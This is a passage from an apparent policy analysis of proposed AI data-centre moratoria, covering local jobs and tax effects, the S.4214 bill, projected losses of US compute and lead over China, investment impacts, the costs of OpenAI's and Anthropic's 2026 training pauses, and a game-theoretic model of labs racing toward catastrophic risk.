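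Developers tend to pick places that are already growing, so comparing those places with ordinary counties would credit the data centre with jobs that were coming anyway. Places with a cancelled project had also attracted developers, which makes them a better guide to what would have happened without the data centre. The comparison is still imperfect because the reasons a project fails, such as a weakening local economy or residents wealthy enough to fight it, could also affect later employment.

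In places that got their first large data centre, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications over the first decade of operation. Both industries are small, so in a typical county these increases come to about 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. The telecommunications jobs appeared only around hyperscale centres, which companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own use, and not around colocation centres, whose owners rent space to other companies.

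Bahar and Wright revised their earlier findings after expanding their sample, so the numbers may change again. The data also end in 2024, before many of the largest AI campuses opened. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says donations don't influence its findings. The result here is less favourable to the industry than the industry's own claims.

The estimates measure gains to one county, so the country loses fewer jobs from a halt than the places that lose projects do. Suppose the 1,000 MW in the earlier example were ten equally sized data centres with 150 local jobs each. The state would lose 1,500 jobs during the halt. The country would lose 600 during the halt and 300 permanently, because the other centres would employ people in other states. Construction adds many more jobs for a few years. At Jay, the developers expected about eight construction jobs for every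 permanent one.

Tax revenue may matter more to a local government than jobs do. Data centres provide nearly half of the revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, according to the Taipei Times editorial. But Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. A state that halts construction therefore loses some revenue but avoids some subsidies, so its net loss could be much smaller than one would expect from the value of the projects.

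The subsidies may also have little influence on where the largest centres go. Bahar and Wright found that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centres, compared with 62 percent in counties with colocation centres. They conclude that power, land and fibre-optic connections determine the location of hyperscale centres. A small subsidy could still determine the choice between two equally good sites, so the 2 percent figure doesn't prove that incentives have no effect.

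If developers choose sites largely for their power supply, the share of halted projects that relocate depends on how many other places can provide enough power soon. A company that loses a 50 MW site can probably find another, but one that needs 1,000 MW may face a queue of several years on every suitable grid. It would then have good reason to keep its place in the original queue, or to build its own power plant. A state with plenty of spare power could therefore halt construction for a year and still have developers waiting to build, while a state with little to offer besides tax breaks might lose them permanently.

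## What a national construction freeze would do to computing capacity and the lead

Developers couldn't avoid a national freeze by moving to another state. How much computing capacity the United States lost would depend on what the freeze covered, how long it lasted and whether the chips could go abroad. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is stricter on these points than "a halt to new data centres" suggests.

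### What the bill would stop

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March as S.4214. It covers sites of any size that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to one server rack, even if nobody uses it for AI.

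The freeze would begin the day the bill became law and stop work already under way. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, has a heading that mentions only the construction of new centres. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a statement from the congresswoman's office, adds the expansion of existing ones. The bill itself also bars "upgrading", which it does not define, and counts server racks as part of a data centre. Replacing old racks with newer ones could therefore break the law, but replacing a failed chip with the same model would probably count as a repair.

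Under its terms, the freeze would end only after Congress passed laws that require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains, and let communities reject a data centre. Those laws would also have to ensure that new centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that they create union jobs. One of the laws would have to end the freeze expressly. A later Congress could also repeal the freeze without meeting these conditions, so they don't determine how long it would last.

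The bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country meets the full list of conditions today, so the ban would at first stop nearly all such exports under American control. It would cover hardware that changes hands abroad, but not the rental of chips already installed there.

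S&P Global (2026) called S.4214 the first bill to propose a national moratorium and thought its broad scope and vague plan suggested "theatrics". S.4214 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), H.R. 9442, in the U.S. House on 24 June. Both bills will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a policy analyst who expects a similar proposal in the new Congress but is unsure how much support it will attract.

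Some of its supporters will have influence there, including Jim McGovern, whom the Times Republican identifies as the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, and Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

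A freeze would still struggle to get enough votes in Congress. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance. A much milder data-centre bill got 57 votes in September and failed, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto a freeze, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. Some Democrats also prefer regulation to a freeze. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package on electricity costs, water use, secrecy agreements and farmland.

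### How capacity would fall behind the baseline

A freeze would stop American capacity from growing, but existing data centres would keep running. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts (GW), according to Stanford figures in La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*. Chips accounted for 11.8 GW, and cooling, networks and other equipment for the rest. In January, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

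The United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power from 2022 to June 2026, and China received less than 10 percent, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The American share was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. If the United States also had 72 percent of the power capacity, it had about 21 GW at the end of 2025.

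Virginia, Texas and New York together had about 25 GW of large data centres operating and 145 GW planned, according to a count by the data company Cleanview cited in Getlen (2026), *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. Developers will never build much of what they plan, as the Texas grid requests showed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares 2.3 GW held up by local bans with 38 GW expected online in 2027. A national freeze that stopped unfinished work could hold up most of the American part of that 38 GW.

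The table shows how far capacity would fall behind in three versions of a freeze. It assumes that American compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year. That is Epoch AI's estimate of how much the world's compute, measured by peak calculating speed, grew in the year to mid-2026, according to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). It also assumes that every site takes 24 months to build, the figure given for a 100 MW site in the United States in Lacalle's *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift* (2026).

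| What the freeze allows | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No building and no chip upgrades | 62% | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| No building; newer chips add 30% a year | 71% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Unfinished sites may open; newer chips add 30% a year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

*US compute as a share of what it would have been without the freeze.*

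S.4214 is closest to the top row if "upgrading" includes new racks, and to the middle row if it doesn't. A freeze that exempted unfinished sites would not affect capacity for the first two years, because every site due to open in that time would already be under construction. If such a freeze lasted only one year, the shortage would appear a year after it ended.

These percentages depend on a baseline in which American compute grows very fast. If it only doubled each year, two years with no building and no upgrades would leave capacity at 25 percent of the baseline instead of 15. Growth may well slow, because capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year and Epoch AI thinks accelerating chip production further would require dramatic economic changes.

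The 30 percent gain from newer chips is an assumption, and the real gain could be much higher at an old site. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 for agentic work, in which an AI system carries out a long task in many steps. If each new chip needed twice the power, a site with a fixed electricity supply could quadruple its capacity for this work by replacing all its H200s. In a test with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput that Epoch AI had calculated.

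There are also fewer old chips left to replace. By mid-2026 the GB300 and closely related chips provided about 73 percent of the world's capacity for agentic work. Epoch AI expects the next upgrade, to Nvidia's VR200, to bring a 2.2-fold gain per chip. Some older buildings lack the liquid cooling that the newest racks need, so operators couldn't upgrade them without construction work.

A freeze would also limit the size of the largest single site, and so the size of the training run a company can carry out in one place. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After a 20-month freeze, the largest American site could have a quarter of the power it would otherwise have had. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but having to move data between them makes this harder.

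### Whether chips or electricity would have run out first

How much capacity a freeze delays depends on what would have limited construction without it. Suppose developers plan to open 10 GW of data centres next year, but the grid can't supply 3 GW of that until the year after. A one-year freeze would delay 7 GW by a year. The other 3 GW would open no later than they would have without the freeze, if the grid can supply them when it ends.

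S.4214 would stop work on data-centre sites but not on power lines or power plants elsewhere, so utilities could use the time to catch up. But they might postpone those projects if their largest customers couldn't build. The ban covers all buildings and equipment on a data-centre site, so it would probably include a company's own generators there. Developers who avoid grid delays by generating their own power would therefore lose more time than those waiting for a connection.

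Lacalle, who opposes a moratorium, says electricity supply and politics hold back American construction, while a shortage of advanced chips holds back China's. If he is right about American electricity supply, some of the capacity he expects the US to lose in a freeze would have arrived late anyway.

If chips are scarce and there is enough power abroad, a US freeze moves new computing capacity to other countries without reducing the world total. Suppose factories make 100 units of AI chips a year, of which 78 would have gone to the United States. Under a freeze, the United States loses all 78 units of new capacity. The world loses nothing if foreign sites have room for all of them, but loses 48 units if those sites have room for only 30.

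S.4214's export clause would block the export of most of the 78 units, and its ban on new sites would leave few places to install them at home. Manufacturers would have to stockpile chips, make fewer, or sell them for other uses. A stockpile would create a compute overhang, although companies would still need finished buildings before they could use the chips. The United States would therefore lose its place as host under a construction ban alone, while S.4214 would also reduce the world's computing capacity.

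### Where the compute could go, and who would control it

Without an export clause, several countries would compete for the displaced chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists almost 24 GW of very large sites announced outside the United States, China and Europe. The UAE and India have 5 GW each, South Korea 4 GW, Canada 3.6 GW, Saudi Arabia 3.5 GW and Brazil 2.5 GW. It forecasts that Europe will reach 21 GW by 2031.

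These places couldn't quickly replace American sites. Even if all the announced sites opened, their combined capacity would be well below the 38 GW that Tom's Hardware gives for 2027 alone. According to the forecast, such large projects may also be riskier than those in the United States or Europe. But building in Europe can be slow, and Lacalle puts the construction time for a 100 MW site in Germany at 42 months.

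An American company can still own a data centre built abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Microsoft built in Canada instead of Virginia, the United States would host a smaller share of the world's compute, but American companies would own the same share. If a state-backed company in the Gulf owned the building and chips and rented them to OpenAI, an American company would be using compute that was foreign in both location and ownership.

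Owning a data centre abroad doesn't give a company full control of it, because the host government can tax it, cut its power or demand access to its capacity. The United States could respond by refusing to supply replacement chips, a threat that would work best while no other country made chips as good. For preserving the American lead, a site in Canada would therefore probably be a closer substitute for a domestic one than a site whose owner and government might later favour another customer.

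Sites in South-East Asia carry a further risk, because Chinese companies already rent chips there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. Stricter enforcement and the new American rule on overseas rental should reduce this leakage. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies from the region to its trade blacklist, according to Lau and colleagues. But officials would have many more chips to track if a freeze sent a large part of America's supply abroad.

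S.4214 would close off most of this trade, including legal sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that, by May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200. If each chip is counted as one H100, the approved chips would amount to about 6 percent of the world's AI compute in January. The bill would block such sales for AI use as long as China lacked comparable laws. This is one of its main provisions, and it means the bill would restrain China as well as America.

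### From lost compute to a shorter lead

The Institute for Progress's estimate of 13 months for a 16-fold compute advantage before distillation, or 3.25 months per doubling, allows a rough conversion:

implied lead in months = 3.25 × log<sub>2</sub>(US compute ÷ Chinese compute)

Here log<sub>2</sub> gives the number of doublings in the ratio. If China doubles its compute while American capacity stands still, the ratio falls from 16 to 8 and the implied lead falls from 13 months to 9.75. China would need four doublings to remove the advantage. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates if American capacity stood still.

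| Growth of Chinese compute | Implied lead after one year | Implied lead after two years | Time until the advantage is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 11.4 months | 9.8 months | 8 years |
| Doubles every year | 9.8 months | 6.5 months | 4 years |
| Grows 2.46-fold a year | 8.8 months | 4.6 months | 3.1 years |

The fastest case uses a 146 percent annual rise in China's "intelligent computing capacity", a figure Lacalle attributes to the Chinese industry ministry. That rate may be too high if the freeze includes an export clause, because China would lose legal access to new American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

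Lacalle argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it has. The rate determines whether the lead grows or shrinks, but a larger existing stock still takes a rival longer to match. By his figures, China can finish a 100 MW site in under a year, but fast construction is of limited use without chips for the buildings.

Suppose that, without a freeze, American compute would grow 2.6-fold a year and China's would double. After a year, the implied American lead would be 14.2 months without the freeze and 9.75 months if the freeze stopped American growth completely, a loss of about 4.5 months. Faster Chinese growth would reduce the remaining lead but not change the loss from the freeze, provided that the freeze itself didn't affect China's growth.

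A complete two-year halt would set the country back 9 months. If operators could install newer chips, the setback would be 3.25 months after one year and 6.5 after two. If unfinished sites could open as well, there would be no setback for two years. A short freeze with exemptions would therefore threaten the lead much less than an open-ended one that stopped all work.

The starting figure of 13 months is uncertain. It is based on a 16-fold advantage between the two countries' top laboratories, but national shares of new compute since 2022 give a ratio of just over seven to one. At 3.25 months per doubling, that implies a lead of about nine months. Planned spending gives a similar ratio. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that five large American technology companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones $102 billion.

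The conversion also treats national capacity as if it all went to training frontier models. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, so these laboratories could keep growing during a freeze by outbidding other users. If their share of American capacity rose from one third to two thirds, their compute would double, which is equivalent to 3.25 months of lead. A laboratory that moved chips from serving customers to research, raising research from 50 to 75 percent of its compute, would gain another 1.9 months. Other businesses would then have less computing capacity and probably pay more for it, so the United States might keep its lead in model quality but lose some of its lead in AI use.

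Algorithmic progress could increase or reduce a freeze's effect on the lead, because a chip shortage slows experiments but also gives laboratories more reason to look for efficient methods. Stanford HAI (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, a much smaller gap than in compute. These counts don't show which country has the best model, but they are a reason to doubt that compute alone determines who leads.

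Distillation would roughly halve these implied leads if it kept working as well as it does now. But American laboratories that trained their models in Canada or the Gulf would keep more of their lead than domestic capacity alone suggests.

### What a freeze would do to investment and growth

Forecasters keep raising their estimates of what the largest technology companies will spend on buildings and equipment. In July, Getlen cited a projection that five of them would spend more than $600 billion in 2026. By November, the forecasting firm Capital Economics expected about $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Goldman Sachs thinks spending in 2027 could reach $1.1 trillion.

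Spending on data-centre construction in the United States was running at about $51 billion a year in April, or roughly 6 percent of the $800 billion. Much of the rest buys chips, servers and other equipment that has to be installed in data centres. A ban on building can therefore hold up far more spending than is spent on construction itself.

A six-month freeze would hold up at most $390 billion, assuming 78 percent of the $1 trillion for 2027 is for American sites, in line with the country's recent share of new compute. The actual amount would be smaller because the total includes warehouses and ordinary equipment that a freeze wouldn't affect. Without an export clause, companies could also spend some of the money abroad. Much of the rest would still be spent later, unless investors stopped believing that the freeze would end.

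Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to American economic growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. It also estimates that a 10 percent annual fall in AI spending from current levels would take about 0.1 points off growth. That estimate is for a decline in investment around 2028, not a legal freeze. If the effect grew in proportion, halving AI spending would take about 0.5 points off growth in the year it happened. An abrupt ban could do more damage if it bankrupted suppliers. Imports would reduce the loss, because much of the money spent on foreign-made chips goes abroad.

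A fall in share prices could hurt the economy more than the lost construction. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that rising share prices are adding about 0.5 percentage points to economic growth this year, because richer households spend more when their investments gain value. He estimates that if the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 20 percent, share prices would instead subtract about 0.5 points from growth. He described that one-point change as a sharp slowdown rather than a recession. If AI spending also halved, the total loss would be about 1.5 points. Nobody knows whether a freeze would cause a 20 percent fall.

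AI-related shares fell sharply after the midterm elections, partly because investors feared construction pauses, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. The fall is poor evidence of what a freeze would cost, because the industry had other bad news at about the same time. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a scandal about Chinese intelligence.

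Spending might also slow without a new law. Brown calculates that the present level of investment would require major AI companies to bring in about $2 trillion by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely, and he expects data-centre construction to ease. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics thinks investors will keep providing money for the next couple of years but is less sure about the years after that. If both are right, a freeze in 2027 would stop much more investment than one in 2029, when companies might already be building less.

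## What a pause costs the company that makes it

A company that pauses alone bears the cost while its rivals keep working, whereas a national freeze would hold back every American AI company at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their work in 2026. Their revenue, funding and share prices since then are some evidence of what a pause costs, though much else was happening to both companies.

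### How a company gains or loses by pausing

Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company that pauses can still sell its current model, so it loses little until its next one would have come out. After that, it is selling an older model than it otherwise would.

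How much a company loses by pausing depends on how easily its customers can switch to a rival. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that many of its large customers have no long-term contract, so they can move their work elsewhere at short notice.

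Some customers switch companies quickly. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on the two companies' models, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers probably switch faster than most. The swing suggests that customers who leave during a pause may come back for the next good model.

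A pause can also bring in money by freeing compute for customers. Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool and says customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for each dollar spent on serving customers.

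If the company moved a tenth of its research compute to serving customers during a pause, its serving capacity would rise by about 25 percent. At the same revenue per unit of capacity, that would bring in about $4 billion more in six months. The real gain would be smaller, because the extra customers would probably pay less and some training chips wouldn't suit serving. The added revenue could still offset part of the cost of a short pause, as long as customers want more of the existing models than the company can supply.

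The effect on staff is less clear. Researchers who want to build stronger models might leave for a rival during a long pause. But the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the laboratories were moving too fast, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has also reassigned dozens of employees to safety projects and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

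### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Each pause in 2026 stopped only part of a company's work. The table separates pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on set tasks.

| Company | Date | What it stopped or postponed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks |
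| OpenAI | Late September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| OpenAI | 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Disclosed 31 August | Riskier reinforcement-learning tasks and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Disclosed 26 October | Pretraining of a new base model | More than a month |
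| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

Axios reported OpenAI's pause in August, and the Associated Press reported its pause in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the shelved release among a series of safety incidents. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed its October delay in the filing for its stock-market listing and warned investors there that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

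Anthropic's last two delays may overlap, since both concern pretraining of a new model. If they are separate and affect the same model, that model is at least ten weeks late. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week halt now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have a year earlier.

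### What happened next at OpenAI

Despite the August halt, OpenAI released GPT-6 in September and sales surged, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI no cumple su meta de ingresos del cuarto trimestre* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose by about 50 percent to roughly $10 billion. Growth then stopped, with annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. That was nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal outlook.

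Shelving GPT-6.1, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, may have reduced OpenAI's sales. People familiar with the company's finances blamed the stall largely on the cool reception of its next model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, according to Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, so its reception can't explain the first seven weeks of flat sales, when OpenAI had no GPT-6.1 to offer. Another possible cause is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in late September and cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5.

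Some reports could make the loss look much larger. In late September, a widely repeated figure put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. By October the figure was about $50 billion, and the difference came from counting partners' gross revenue, according to Freedom Bunker. Anyone who compared the September report with the November figure would wrongly conclude that revenue had fallen by $20 billion.

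In late October, OpenAI also lowered its fundraising target from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By then it had corrected its revenue figures and technology shares were falling more widely, so investors had enough reason to pay less even if they didn't care about the pauses.

### What happened next at Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47 percent in the third, according to figures in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor site. Its pause of some reinforcement learning in the third quarter was probably not the main cause of the slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames customers' dislike of several Claude models, which Anthropic had trained before the pause, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By late October, he considered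 the new Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, so the pause hadn't kept Anthropic from regaining the lead.

The delay announced on 30 November can't have affected sales yet, because customers would have waited months for the new model anyway. Investors could react at once, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day to $106.45. By 3 December they had reached $121.04, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), from the same investor site.

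This doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. The shares had fallen after their debut on 19 November but had been recovering since 25 November. Index funds also had a reason to buy on 30 November, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, as *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) had reported. There were rumours of strong November revenue and of an announcement about encryption. Anthropic had already disclosed one pretraining delay in October, so the share price may already have reflected the possibility of another.

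If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and changed nothing else, the company would lose about 1 percent of its value, or roughly $1 a share, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that the shares had fallen by about 10 percent on their second day of trading, during a general fall in AI stocks. A loss of $1 would be hard to see among movements of that size. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose many customers to OpenAI, the loss would have been larger, but other news could still have hidden it.

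The 2026 pauses are a poor guide to what a longer or compulsory pause would cost. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had stopped alone. Demand for AI was growing, so a company's revenue could rise during a pause even if it would have risen more without one. Companies also choose when to pause, and Anthropic announced its longest delay just after raising $93.5 billion from new shareholders, when it could most easily afford one. These three factors make the pauses look cheaper than a forced halt would be. However, OpenAI's pauses may look more expensive than they were, because they followed security failures that could have driven customers away even without a pause.

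### Paying for compute during a pause

AI companies book computing capacity years before they know how much they will need. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and it owes most of that money no matter how little capacity it uses. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains why the published totals for all its contracts aren't directly comparable. Reuters took its figure of $518 billion over a decade from an early draft of the prospectus, while MarketWatch's $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make.

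Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). That averages $41 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the second quarter's pace. OpenAI has commitments of about $750 billion by the end of the decade and annualised revenue of $50 billion.

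Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this money is a bet on speed and prevents the companies from slowing down. Fixed payments make lost revenue more dangerous because they stay the same when sales fall. But Anthropic would owe the $41 billion a year with or without a pause, so the possible cost of a pause is the lost revenue, not the payments. The fixed payments average about $4.8 billion over six weeks. Anthropic can use the chips for customers or safety research during a pause, so it would waste that money only if they sat idle.

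The longer a pause lasts, the greater the risk that Anthropic will be paying for computing capacity it can't sell. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so new chips would keep arriving throughout a one-year pause, and by then customers might be leaving for rivals' newer models. Anthropic could avoid some of the cost by ending its contracts with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which it can do at 90 days' notice once their initial periods finish in early 2027.

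Cash reserves also determine how long a company can afford to wait. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale. With the proceeds of that sale, it could cover more than five years of fixed payments at the average rate, even with no revenue. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would cover less than one year's payments if its $750 billion of commitments fall evenly between now and the end of 2030. A long pause that reduced sales would therefore be riskier for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

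### Why competition makes each company faster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the choice each laboratory faces. Three laboratories start when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and each chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. A larger research share brings a laboratory sooner to the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies. Each laboratory tries to maximise

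payoff = exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (*Πp* + *B*)

where:

- *H* is the cumulative hazard from all three laboratories, so exp(−*H*) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe;
- *T* is the number of months the laboratory takes to reach the final milestone;
- *r* is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month;
- *Π* is a commercial prize that one laboratory wins, and *p* is this laboratory's chance of winning it;
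- *B* is what the laboratory is worth without the prize.

Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are level. The winner gets half of the industry's total value.

With these numbers, if one laboratory arrived six weeks late and the others arrived on time, its chance of winning would fall from 33 to 31 percent and its payoff would fall by about 3.7 percent, before counting any benefit from lower risk. A six-month delay would reduce its payoff by about 15 percent. These estimates assume that the laboratory never makes up the lost time.

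A laboratory slows down only if the added safety is worth more to it than the lost time. Gan measures that safety by the "value of a month", the reduction in cumulative hazard for each extra month of delay when all three laboratories slow down. A laboratory that slows down alone gets only a third of this reduction, because the other two stay as dangerous as before. Each month, it loses 0.25 percent of its payoff to discounting and 2.5 percent to worse odds of winning. A racing laboratory will therefore accept more delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

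A rule that binds all three laboratories leaves each one's chance of winning unchanged, and the industry gets the whole reduction in hazard. Another month is then worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25 percent. In the baseline, the value of a month falls as laboratories slow down, so the common rule leads to a much lower speed. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each of the two forces that make laboratories race.

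| Case | Value of a month at which laboratories stop slowing | Compute for research | Months to final milestone | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

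Removing the contest for the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 under a common rule. Gan therefore attributes over 90 percent of the gap to the contest. But that share depends on whether he removes the contest before or after making laboratories count all the danger they add. If they already count it, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap. The contest and the neglect of danger strengthen each other, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed.

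In theory, complete openness would remove both forces. If every laboratory immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each one's research would make all of them more dangerous. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

Most of the model's numbers are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, and he sets the strength of competition to match. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it doesn't measure how strong competition is. If competition were half as strong as he sets it, laboratories would spend 8 percent of their compute on research and the probability of catastrophe would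 be 49 percent.

The result also depends on the risk being high. If a full-speed race carried a 25 percent risk, removing the contest first would close 69 percent of the gap, while removing it second would close only 20 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, the assumed race is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

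For a company weighing a pause, the model's largest omission is revenue from customers. In the model, a laboratory earns nothing from compute it moves from research to serving paying customers, but Anthropic's accounts suggest it could earn a lot. The model also leaves out the customers a company would lose by selling older AI models. Including both effects could make a pause look cheaper or more expensive.

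### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan's model shows a very large difference between pausing alone and pausing under a common rule. The table shows what happens when one laboratory limits its research and its two rivals choose their best response. Gan doesn't report the restrained laboratory's chances of winning, but they can be calculated from his formulas.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Its chance of winning the prize | Risk of catastrophe if it acts alone | Risk if the rule binds all three |
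|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 1 in 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 1 in 5 | 68% | 52% |
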